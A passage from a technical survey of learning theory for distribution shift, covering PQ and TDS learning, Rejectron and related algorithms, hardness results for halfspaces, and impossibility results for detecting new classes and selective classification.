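Rejectron finds each challenger by training on data in which each still-answered test input has the opposite of the label $f$ gives it. Usually no rule in the class fits such data perfectly, so the algorithm needs the rule with the fewest errors. A procedure that always finds this rule is called an empirical risk minimiser (ERM).

This is a problem for halfspaces, which split the input space along a flat boundary and label one side 1 and the other 0. Linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits the data perfectly, if one exists. Otherwise, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that Rejectron needs an ERM even when the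 training inputs follow a distribution as simple as a Gaussian.

Ordinary training software can replace the minimiser, but the proof then no longer applies. If the search misses a challenger that disagrees with $f$ on many test inputs, Rejectron can stop while $f$ still makes many errors.

### Reliable agnostic learning

In agnostic learning, the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner must come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest error rate in the class. Kalai and Kanade showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning needs only a weaker ability, called reliable agnostic learning. In its positive form, the learner must find a classifier that satisfies

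$$\text{false positives}\le\epsilon,\qquad \text{false negatives}\le\text{opt}_++\epsilon$$

for any distribution of labelled examples. Both rates are shares of all examples, and $\text{opt}_+$ is the lowest false-negative rate among rules in the class that have no false positives. A spam filter that may miss some spam but must almost never block a genuine message has this kind of goal. The negative form swaps the two labels, and reliable learning requires both forms.

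Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner to choose what to reject:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $c$ and separate the inputs that it labels 0 from those it labels 1.
2. Among the inputs with $c(x)=0$, mix training examples, which keep their true labels, with test inputs, which all get the label 1.
3. Run the positive reliable learner on this mixture and reject the inputs that it labels 1. Repeat until it finds few further test inputs to reject.
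4. Do the same for the inputs with $c(x)=1$, with the labels swapped.

The true rule $f^*$ has no false positives on the mixture, because every example labelled 0 is a training example with its true label. Among the test inputs in the mixture, $f^*$ assigns 1 exactly where $c$ is wrong. The reliable learner can miss only slightly more of the examples labelled 1 than $f^*$ does, so if $c$ still makes many errors, there are still many inputs to reject. The limit on false positives keeps the rejection rate on $P$ low.

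Reliable learning also reduces to PQ learning. Given any labelled data, the examples labelled 0 serve as training data and those labelled 1 as unlabelled deployment inputs. The resulting classifier assigns 1 to every input that the PQ learner refuses or labels 1. False positives are rare because the PQ learner rarely refuses training inputs. Since each problem reduces to the other, they are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

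This equivalence makes conjunctions a hard case. A conjunction is a rule such as "has stripes and has hooves", which gives the label 1 only if every condition holds. Conjunctions are easy to learn in PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the standard setting where $P=Q$ and labels have no noise, because the learner can simply keep every condition that holds in all the positive examples.

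Suppose the true rule is a DNF formula, which gives the label 1 if at least one of $s$ conjunctions holds. None of these conjunctions has false positives, and at least one covers $1/s$ or more of the positive examples. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a classifier nearly as good. If the two labels are about equally common, this classifier is slightly better than guessing, and standard methods can boost it to high accuracy. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would therefore give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas. Leslie Valiant posed the problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently in 1984, and Klivans, Patel and colleagues still describe it as open.

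PQ learning does seem easier than full agnostic learning. A parity rule, for example, labels an input 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. The labels of 110 and 011 determine the label of 101, their bitwise sum, so a learner can answer every input that is a sum of training inputs and reject the rest. With noisy labels, which agnostic learning allows, nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities, and several cryptographic systems depend on the problem being hard.

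### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced a task that looks easier, known as TDS learning. The learner receives the same data as in PQ learning, but it either rejects the deployment data as a whole or accepts and returns a classifier that answers every input. With high probability, it must satisfy two requirements:

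- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on $Q$ is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if $Q=P$, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but it allows rejection after even the slightest shift.

Testing directly whether $P$ and $Q$ are close can take a number of samples exponential in $d$. The 2023 method compares only moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ features. If the moments match, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. This works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared gap under $P$. The squared gap is a polynomial, so matching moments keep it small under $Q$ too.

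A PQ learner can easily be turned into a TDS learner. Suppose the inputs it accepts but mislabels make up at most 1% of $Q$. If its selector refuses more than 2% of the deployment inputs, the TDS learner rejects the whole set. Otherwise it answers every input, and its error rate is at most 3%, apart from sampling error. Going from TDS to PQ learning looks harder, because rejecting the whole set doesn't identify the unfamiliar inputs in it.

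### Turning a rejection into a selector

Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that a TDS learner that works for every $P$ can also be converted into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time.

Suppose the TDS learner reads $m=1{,}000$ unlabelled inputs. It accepts 99% of the time if they all come from $P$, but only 49% of the time if they all come from $Q$. If we start with 1,000 inputs from $P$ and replace them one at a time with inputs from $Q$, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.05 points or more. If we put an unknown input in that position and fix the other 999 at suitable values, the learner is slightly more likely to accept when the unknown input came from $P$ than when it came from $Q$. This gives us a test for single inputs, but its advantage over chance is only about $1/m$.

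Boosting combines many weak tests into a strong one. Standard methods such as AdaBoost reweight the inputs after each round and need a new weak test for the reweighted data. But the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data, in which case it returns a classifier instead of a test. That classifier is accurate on the reweighted data but may be inaccurate on $Q$.

The reduction therefore splits the input space into regions, using an adapted form of a method called martingale boosting. It runs the TDS learner on the training and deployment inputs within a region. If the learner rejects too often, the resulting weak test sends inputs that look more like training data one way and the rest another. Splitting ends when a region falls into one of these cases:

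| Region | What the selector does | Why this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner nearly always accepts | Answers with the learner's classifier | Soundness limits errors on the deployment inputs there |
| Contains a negligible share of $P$ | Refuses | Few inputs from $P$ are lost |
| Contains a negligible share of $Q$ | Answers with any fixed label | Few deployment inputs can be wrong |

In the last case, the algorithm can ignore the true labels because PQ learning counts only errors on $Q$. Inputs that never reach such a region pass through about $m^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ weak tests, which are enough to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs with few mistakes.

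The theorem is more useful as a comparison of the two tasks' difficulty than as a practical method. In the version for imperfect labels, the main term in the running time is the TDS learner's running time multiplied by roughly $m^6$, which is $10^{18}$ for $m=1{,}000$. The selector also has to run the TDS learner again to route each new input.

### Hardness for halfspaces and a way around it

PQ learning was already known to be hard for halfspaces, so the equivalence makes TDS learning hard for them too. With an arbitrary training distribution, TDS learning a halfspace to 1% error is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of on the order of 100 halfspaces. Whether an efficient algorithm can learn an intersection of even two is a long-standing open question. TDS learning is probably still hard when all inputs are some distance from the boundary, because conjunctions are halfspaces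 with such a margin.

Label queries made before deployment avoid the problem. The learner can request the correct label of any point it chooses, but only before it sees the deployment inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces in this setting.

For a boundary through the origin, the algorithm queries the labels of random points around the origin, then adds up the points with one label and subtracts those with the other. The resulting vector is nearly perpendicular to the boundary. The selector accepts only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary for their labels to be certain. If too many training inputs lie close to the boundary, a linear transformation spreads them out so that a share of at least about $1/(4d)$ becomes safe to answer. The algorithm repeats this with the remaining inputs until at most a share $\epsilon$ of $P$ is unanswered.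 With high probability, no accepted answer is wrong, and the learner needs no unlabelled deployment inputs.

The queries can be hard to answer because the algorithm can query any point in the input space. If the inputs are photographs, a random point is probably visual noise that nobody could label as a horse or a deer.

### Efficient algorithms for known training distributions

Another way to avoid the hardness is to assume a particular distribution for the training inputs while leaving $Q$ arbitrary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives the first such PQ learners for several standard classes, including halfspaces and decision trees. Their training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over bit strings.

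Their method also addresses a weakness of moment matching. Suppose a feature has a mean square of 1 in training. If one deployment input in 10,000 has the value 1,000, the mean square rises to about 101, and a moment test rejects the entire set. The 2024 algorithm instead searches for a polynomial whose mean square is far larger on the deployment inputs than on the training inputs. It rejects the inputs where this polynomial is very large, since nearly all of them are outliers, and repeats the search. When it finishes, the mean square of every low-degree polynomial on the accepted part of $Q$ is at most a fixed multiple of its mean square on $P$. A polynomial that fits the training labels well therefore also fits most of the accepted deployment inputs.

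The same filter gives a tolerant TDS learner, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most a chosen $\theta$. Without label noise, its error rate is at most $2\theta+\epsilon$.

For noise-free halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, the PQ learner takes time $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$, whereas earlier algorithms needed time exponential in a power of $d$. With noisy labels, the bound is $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^4)}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, that exponent is on the order of 10,000, so the bound is polynomial in $d$ but too large to be a useful estimate of practical running time.

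*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) weakens the condition on the rules. The average gap between the two polynomials around the rule must still be small, but the average squared gap need not be. For DNF formulas with $s$ conjunctions and uniform training inputs, this reduces the running time at constant error from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. With arbitrary training inputs, even a single conjunction is probably too hard.

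The algorithm first trains a classifier, then separately filters the deployment inputs that the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. The filter only limits how many times larger an average can be on the accepted inputs than in training. It doesn't make the accepted inputs match the training data exactly, because that can be impossible. For example, suppose that training inputs are spread evenly from $-1$ to 1, deployment inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier outputs 1 for inputs of at least 0. A selector that refuses few inputs from $P$ must accept nearly all the deployment inputs. The classifier outputs 1 on all of these but on only half of the training inputs.

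Label noise still weakens the guarantee considerably. If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of inputs in both training and deployment, and the selector may refuse 5% of $P$, the guarantee allows inputs that are accepted and misclassified to make up about $0.1\%+0.2\%/0.05=4.1\%$ of $Q$, plus $\epsilon$.

Noise also makes learning slower. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studies a stricter form of TDS learning. The usual form for noisy labels allows roughly three times the best rule's error even when nothing shifts, so hardness results for agnostic learning carry over only to the stricter form. In that form, learning halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs requires time $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as many common methods do.

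It remains open whether PQ and TDS learning are equally hard for a fixed training distribution. The 2026 reduction does not settle this because it runs the TDS learner within regions, and a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues cite constant-depth circuits with uniform training inputs as a case with an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Chandrasekaran and colleagues now give a PQ learner for that case that runs in time $d^{(\log s)^{O(t)}}$ for circuits of size $s$ and depth $t$.

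### Sequential decisions and more than two labels

Goel and colleagues designed SeqRejectron for sequences of actions. It must rarely stop a run in the training environment, and its expected cost in the new environment must be close to the expert's until it stops. For example, a car trained on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard.

The algorithm compares the policy it has chosen with $K$ validators, which are other policies that fit the expert's recordings. If the validators and one more policy are all drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that the extra policy departs from the chosen policy before any validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$. With 99 validators, this bound is 1%, however long the run is. A game-theoretic argument extends the bound to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's.

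For deterministic policies, finding validators reduces to a standard type of training problem, but the reduction requires a solver for that problem, much as Rejectron requires an ERM. For policies that choose actions at random, the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. No comparable reduction is known for this version.

SeqRejectron allows any set of actions. But Slice-and-Dice, the TDS algorithms, the equivalence theorem, the query algorithm and both filters assume two labels, so none of them directly covers the ten-label animal classifier. URejectron works with that classifier, but its search over pairs of rules requires a stronger minimiser than an ordinary ERM.

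## Can new classes be rejected after training on known classes alone?

PQ learning requires every deployment input to have a correct label in $\mathcal{Y}$. A zebra sent to the ten-label animal classifier has no correct label, and the training data contain no zebras to learn from. Fang and colleagues study when a learner can still be sure of rejecting such inputs. Without assumptions about the new classes, it can't be sure, however many known animals it trains on. Several assumptions about the new classes make it possible, but training data from the known classes can't confirm them.

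### What the learner has to achieve

In this theory, a share $\pi$ of deployment inputs has the new-class label $K+1$, and the rest follow the training distribution $P$, so no known animal arrives as a charcoal drawing. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and returns a rule $h$ that gives each input one of the $K+1$ labels. With the 0/1 loss, the error of $h$ is

$$\text{err}_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)\,\text{err}_{\text{known}}(h)+\pi\,\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h).$$

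Here $\text{err}_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known-class inputs that $h$ mislabels or rejects, and $\text{err}_{\text{new}}$ is the share of new-class inputs that it accepts. Unlike selective risk, this error counts every rejected horse as a mistake. If 20% of the inputs are new, a rule that rejects everything has an error of 80%, and a classifier that labels every known-class input correctly but never rejects has an error of 20%.

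A scenario is a pair of distributions, one for the known classes and one for the new ones. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable for a set of scenarios if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\text{err}_\pi(A(S))\big]-\inf_{h}\text{err}_\pi(h)\le\epsilon(n)$$

for every scenario in the set and every $\pi$ below 1, where $S$ is the training sample and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The comparison is with the best rule in a chosen class, so the definition doesn't demand zero error. It does demand that the same $\epsilon(n)$ work everywhere, although the learner knows neither the scenario nor $\pi$.

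### When new and known inputs overlap

Suppose the inputs of a single known class are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$. The new class is uniform on $[1,2]$ in one scenario and on $[0.5,1.5]$ in another. The training data look the same in both scenarios, so the learner has to use the same rule for both.

Suppose 80% of deployment inputs are new. In the first scenario, accepting exactly $[0,1]$ gives no errors. In the second, the same rule accepts half of the new inputs, for an error of 40%. Rejecting everything above 0.5 would lower the error to 10%, from losing half of the known inputs. If the learner accepts a fraction $a$ of the inputs between 0.5 and 1, its error exceeds the lowest possible one by $0.1(1-a)$ in the first scenario and $0.3a$ in the second. For any $a$, at least one of these excesses is 7.5 percentage points or more, and more training data can't lower that bound.

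Even a learner that knows the new class fills $[0.5,1.5]$ can't reliably choose a near-best rule without knowing $\pi$, the share of inputs that are new. The best rule accepts all of $[0,1]$ when 20% of inputs are new, but rejects the upper half of that interval when 80% are. If the learner accepts a fraction $a$ of the inputs in that upper half, its error exceeds the best rule's by $0.3(1-a)$ in the first case and $0.3a$ in the second, so the excess is at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

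Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition from this conflict. For every scenario and every $\pi$,

$$\inf_h\text{err}_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_h\text{err}_{\text{known}}(h)+\pi\inf_h\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h).$$

In other words, a single rule must be able to do nearly as well as possible on both known and new inputs. In the overlapping scenario, accepting everything brings the known-class error to zero and rejecting everything brings the new-class error to zero, so the right side is zero. The left side is 10% at both $\pi=0.2$ and $\pi=0.8$. If the set contains all possible scenarios, detection is unlearnable for every class of rules that offers any choice about what to reject.

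Knowing $\pi$ removes part of the difficulty. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a learner can then match the best rule in some scenarios where classes overlap, although that rule still makes errors. They also show that rejecting new inputs first and classifying the rest afterwards can be a mistake when classes overlap. Suppose two known classes each supply 30% of deployment inputs, new classes supply 40%, and all three groups look identical. A detector that only compares known with new accepts everything, since 60% of inputs are known. The classifier then gets 70% of inputs wrong, while rejecting everything would get 60% wrong.

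AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for it. Suppose the known class again fills $[0,1]$, and the new class fills the lower half in one scenario and the upper half in the other. A score that ranks the upper half higher has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first scenario and 0.25 in the second. The two values average 0.5 for any score, because an equal mixture of the two new classes is the known distribution. *GradPCA* (2025) states more generally that for any detector and any known-class distribution, some new-class distribution makes the detector no better than guessing.

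### The same limit for a selective classifier

A deployed selective classifier has to refuse both new-class inputs and known-class inputs that it would probably mislabel. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) studies this combined problem, selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The user sets the minimum share of known-class inputs that the classifier must accept. Subject to that minimum, the classifier should minimize a weighted sum of its selective risk on known classes and the share of new-class inputs it accepts. This objective doesn't depend on the proportion of new-class inputs in deployment.

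Franc and colleagues prove that no learner that chooses from at least two different selectors can come arbitrarily close to the optimum for all distributions using known-class data alone. The two half-intervals show why. Suppose the classifier never mislabels a known input, and the selector must accept at least half of the known inputs. If the new class fills one half of the interval, the best selector accepts only the other half, and so accepts none of the new inputs. But any selector's acceptance rate on new inputs, averaged over the two scenarios, equals its acceptance rate on known inputs, which is at least 50%. It therefore accepts at least half of the new inputs in at least one scenario, where the best selector accepts none.

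This is why a labelled sample of the ten animals could bound the error rate on known animals but not the acceptance rate for zebras. Franc and colleagues call it futile to look for an efficient learner that uses only known-class data and makes no assumption about the distributions. Their method also uses unlabelled deployment data.

### Disjoint inputs are still not enough

If no input can come from both a known and a new class, a perfect rule exists. The learner may still be unable to find it, and the chosen set of rules may not contain it.

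Suppose each available rule accepts one interval and rejects everything else. Known inputs are equally often 1 or 3, and every new input is 2. Any interval that contains both 1 and 3 also contains 2. Accepting all three numbers is best if new inputs make up less than a third of deployment, and accepting only one of the known numbers is better if they make up more. As before, the best rule depends on the unknown $\pi$, even though known and new inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable for the set of all non-overlapping scenarios if the accept/reject rules have a finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

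Fully connected neural networks, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, have a finite VC dimension at any fixed size. Fang and colleagues find that there is a network size at which detection is learnable in all non-overlapping scenarios if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, any suitably larger network also works. The result also covers detectors that threshold the largest softmax output.

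Digital images satisfy this finiteness condition. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32$ pixels with three colour values of 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. But finiteness helps little. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if there are $M$ possible inputs, the learner has $M/3$ training examples and 20% of deployment inputs come from new classes, then for every learner there is a non-overlapping scenario in which its expected error is at least 20%. A classifier that labels every known-class input correctly and never rejects would also have an error of 20%.

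In the 2022 conference version of their work, Fang and colleagues conjectured that learning would succeed if the class of rules is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense and, for each scenario, contains a rule that is nearly best on both known and new inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a counterexample in which known inputs fill $[0,1]$ except for a tiny gap, and all new inputs sit at one point in that gap. Each rule accepts all of $[0,1]$ except one point, so the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a rule that separates the new point from the known inputs. But a finite sample leaves gaps everywhere, and the learner can't tell which one contains the new class.

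If it accepts a fraction $a$ of the interval, its error averaged over the possible positions of the new point is

$$\pi a+(1-\pi)(1-a),$$

which is never below the smaller of $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. With 20% new inputs, the learner can't guarantee an error below 20%. The limit that Garov and Chaudhuri state, $\pi(1-\pi)$, is 16% here.

The counterexample also rules out non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that Garov and Chaudhuri add. Fang and colleagues' definition requires uniform learnability, in which a sample size fixed in advance works for every scenario. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner keeps drawing examples until its own stopping rule is met. It must eventually stop and then meet the error target with high probability, but the number of examples may depend on the scenario, so a user can't know beforehand how much data it will need.

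### Accepting only what no new class could produce

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious rule that accepts an input only if a new class could not produce it under any scenario that could have generated the training examples. If the true scenario is among those considered, the rule never accepts a new-class input. The remaining question is how many known-class inputs it rejects.

Suppose the training inputs are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.8. If we assume only that known and new inputs don't overlap, a new class could produce any other number, so the learner accepts only those three. If we also assume that every new input is more than 0.1 away from every possible known input, a new class can't produce 0.28, which is only 0.08 from 0.2, but it could produce 0.6. The learner therefore accepts everything from 0.1 to 0.45 and from 0.7 to 0.9. If another training example arrives at 0.55, the learner also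 accepts 0.6.

With more data, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all known inputs. If these inputs lie within an interval of length 1, the proof requires about 15,200 examples to get the rejection rate below 1% with 99% probability. The proof divides the space into cells no wider than the separation distance and requires the sample to hit every cell that matters for the rejection rate. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, and the same calculation gives about $5\times10^{21}$ examples for ten features. Real data may need far fewer if they fill only a small part of the space.

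Garov and Chaudhuri work out which further assumptions are enough when known and new inputs don't overlap:

| Further assumption | Learnable if the learner decides when to stop? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| New inputs lie more than a known distance from known ones | Yes | Only if the known region also has a bounded diameter |
| The density of known inputs, or of new ones, is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the known region also has a bounded diameter |
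| The known region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The known region is convex and known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a bounded diameter |

Without a bound on the diameter, known inputs could form any number of distant clusters, and a sample of fixed size would miss most of them.

Smoothness means that the density can't change by more than $C r^\gamma$ over a distance $r$, for constants $C$ and $\gamma$ that the learner knows. The new-class density is zero at known inputs, so if it is smooth, it must be small close to them. In one dimension, let $C=10$ and $\gamma=1$, and let the known inputs lie in an interval of length 1. If the learner divides the interval into cells 0.001 wide and accepts only the cells that contain a training example, it accepts at most 1% of new-class inputs. If the known density is smooth, the learner can estimate it and reject regions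 where it is low, without needing a fixed separation distance. Garov and Chaudhuri note that Gaussian densities are smooth enough. But a Gaussian gives every point a positive density, so if the known class is exactly Gaussian, no new class can avoid overlapping it.

Convexity means that everything between two known inputs is also known. On a line, the learner can accept all numbers between its smallest and largest example, here 0.2 to 0.8, and about 740 examples keep the rejection rate below 1% with 95% probability. In the plane this can fail, because if 99% of known inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the polygon spanned by any finite sample misses almost the whole edge. Requiring the distribution of known inputs to have a density rules out this case, but they may still be concentrated in an extremely thin ring, so no fixed sample size is enough.

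Fang and colleagues have a related positive result, which assumes that the class of rules has limited complexity and contains a perfect rule for each scenario. It also assumes that the density of an equal mixture of known and new inputs stays between $1/b$ and $b$ on a space of finite volume. This density bound prevents new inputs from concentrating at a single point, as they do in the counterexample. A rule that wrongly accepts a region of volume $v$ therefore lets in at most a fraction $2bv$ of new inputs there.

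These results extend to several known classes. If known and new inputs don't overlap, a learnable detector followed by a learnable classifier solves the full problem. However, known-class inputs must keep following $P$, so rejecting a charcoal horse doesn't count as an error in this theory.

### Results since 2025

Learning with one known class resembles an older problem, learning from positive examples only. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) traces that problem to Leslie Valiant's early papers, which mention the task of telling elephants from non-elephants without describing every non-elephant. Work from 1987 onwards found that almost no interesting class of rules can be learned this way. Even straight-line boundaries in the plane can't be learned, because a line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. A learner that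 has seen a few points on the circle therefore can't tell which of the rest is new.

Lee and colleagues show that every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the learner also has unlabelled examples from a reference distribution. The simplest version assumes that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as common in deployment as in the reference distribution. The reference data can include any amount of irrelevant material, but adding more makes $\sigma$ smaller, and the number of examples needed for a target error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/(\epsilon\sigma)^2$.

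Their algorithm repeatedly solves a constrained optimization problem. A simplified procedure shows why repetition helps. Among the rules that accept all positive examples, it finds the one that rejects the most reference inputs, removes those inputs, and repeats until no rule removes many more. As in Rejectron, the true rule is always a candidate, so the procedure can't stop while many non-elephants are left. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm in this setting for rules that accept a union of intervals. These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems because the reference data must cover the new inputs too.

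*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives detectors from assumptions about the new-class distribution and finds that different assumptions lead to different detectors. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives conditions under which detection is guaranteed to fail when training ignores the labels. Detection can fail this way with the cat, which is new to a dog/vehicle classifier but not to an animal/vehicle one, because a detector trained on the pictures alone can't distinguish the two cases.

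### Do real data meet the conditions?

Detectors often do reasonably well on benchmarks despite these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real distributions may have favourable properties, such as a gap between known and new inputs, and that benchmarks test something closer to an average case than a worst case. This is plausible when the task is to tell handwritten digits from photographs of textures. They concede that their positive results do not fully explain why detectors work in a wide range of applications. That success is also limited. When Li and colleagues used ImageNet as the known data and set thresholds to accept 95% of known inputs, scores based on a classifier's logits still accepted over 60% of new-class inputs on average.

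Using the reply as a guarantee would require checking the gap on test sets with correct labels. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted a trained class as new. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined the new-class images that a detector accepted most confidently. On ImageNet-based test sets, many seemed to show a known class or an ambiguous one. On surgical and industrial image sets, most were real errors in which the detector confused classes of similar shape, texture or colour, which is evidence against a comfortable gap there.

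The gap must also exist in the features the detector uses. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and new images, an advantage no real detector has. For ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest model they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. Scale alone hadn't made the known and new images easy to separate. This doesn't prove that their features overlap, because a curved boundary might separate them better.

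Even if a gap exists, it may be hard to find without new-class data. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated known images from a particular set of new ones, which improved a distance-based detector by over 10 points on average. But in one test, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on two other sets, one of textures and one of plants and animals. The distance that the theory treats as known in advance therefore depends on which new classes arrive.

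A developer can hold out some known classes, train on the rest and measure how many of the held-out inputs the detector accepts, but it is uncertain how far the result carries over to other new classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "new" class. The network classified bottles and cans as new, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

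## Can one selector serve both kinds of input?

PQ learning assumes that every deployment input has a label in $\mathcal{Y}$. The theory of Fang and colleagues assumes that known classes keep their training distribution, so any input that training could not have produced must belong to a new class. If a deployed animal classifier receives both charcoal horses and zebras, neither assumption holds. No selector can handle both kinds of input without some assumption about labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data from deployment, and a small example shows why.

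### Two worlds with the same data

Training inputs are numbers spread evenly over $[0,1]$. Numbers below 0.5 are labeled "lower" and the others are labeled "upper". In deployment, a share $q$ of the inputs lies on $[3,4]$, and the rest are distributed like the training inputs.

In world A, the threshold rule still applies on $[3,4]$, so the inputs there belong to the class "upper". In world B, they belong to a new class, so any answer is wrong. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data are the same in both worlds, so the learner has to use the same selector in both.

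Suppose the selector accepts a fraction $b$ of the inputs on $[3,4]$ and the classifier answers "upper". As shares of all deployment inputs, the costs are

$$\text{errors in B}=bq,\qquad \text{correct answers lost in A}=(1-b)q,$$

and they always sum to $q$. If $q=20\%$, refusing all these inputs loses 20 correct answers per 100 inputs in world A, and accepting them all produces 20 errors per 100 in world B. Accepting half at random costs 10 per 100 in either world. Answering "lower" would be wrong in both. More training data or a better network can change $b$, but not the sum.

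The impossibility results for training on known classes alone relied on the learner not having information about where new inputs would appear. Here it has exact information about where the unfamiliar inputs are and how common they are, and lacks only their labels.

If a user could assign world A a probability $p$, they could apply Chow's rule. Answering "upper" is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the classifier should answer when $1-p$ is below the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.1, the user would have to be more than 90% sure of world A. But the data fit both worlds equally well, so $p$ has to come from a source other than the data.

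### Adding an "unknown" label

In PQ learning, the class of permitted rules determines this choice. Suppose the class contains all thresholds. Every threshold that fits a large training sample lies close to 0.5, so all of them assign the label "upper" on $[3,4]$. Rejectron refuses inputs on which the rules that fit the training data disagree, so it accepts inputs in $[3,4]$. That is right in world A, but in world B it produces errors on a share $q$ of deployment inputs. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because no rule in the class describes world B.

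The permitted rules can now use a third label, "unknown". Each rule has two cut points and answers "lower" below the first, "upper" between them and "unknown" above the second. World A has its second cut point above 4, and world B has its second between 1 and 3. Both fit the training data, which contain no example labelled "unknown". A rule with its second cut point at 2 therefore contradicts the answer "upper" on all of $[3,4]$, and Rejectron refuses those inputs if their share exceeds its tolerance. This protects the selector in world B, but in world A it refuses inputs it could have answered correctly.

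Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers two labels, so it doesn't directly apply to these rules. One way to use it is to replace the labels with a yes/no question. After the classifier is trained on one sample, each input in a fresh labelled sample is marked 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A new-class input would always get 0. Rejectron can learn this marking rule, and the selector answers only where Rejectron predicts 1 and doesn't abstain. The theorem then limits wrong answers of every kind, including answers to new-class inputs, as long as the true marking rule belongs to the class of rules chosen for Rejectron.

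In the example, suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on $[0,1]$. The true marking rule is then a single cut point in world B and always 1 in world A. A class with VC dimension 1 contains both rules. With 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled examples and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem limits wrong answers to about 6.3% of deployment inputs and Rejectron's abstentions to about 3.2% of $P$. If $q=20\%$, the selector must refuse at least two thirds of the inputs on $[3,4]$ in world B. Since it can't distinguish the two worlds, it refuses as many in world A.

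Three conditions remain:

- **Unlabelled deployment inputs.** Rejectron still needs a batch of them.
- **A class of limited richness.** If any set of inputs could be "unknown", Rejectron might refuse almost everything, as it can with very flexible classifiers.
- **Labels that the input determines.** If a violin and a viola produce identical pictures, no rule can mark the answer "violin" as right for one and wrong for the other.

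The extra label isn't always necessary. If the original class of rules contained intervals instead of thresholds, a rule that answers "upper" only between 0.5 and 2 would also fit the training data. Rejectron would then refuse $[3,4]$ with just two labels. Whether a selector refuses a new class can therefore depend on a choice of rules made without considering new classes.

### The best selector when the distributions are known

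Suppose now that the user knows the density of known-class inputs, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the density of new-class inputs, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The SCOD problem, which combines selective classification with the rejection of new classes, then has an exact solution, which Franc and colleagues derive. Among selectors that accept at least a share $t$ of known-class inputs, the best one minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)R+\alpha A,$$

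where $R$ is the selective risk on known classes, $A$ is the share of new-class inputs it accepts, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

The selector never needs to accept more than $t$. If it did, it could refuse some accepted inputs at random, which would leave $R$ unchanged and could only lower $A$. With known-class acceptance fixed at $t$, the objective becomes

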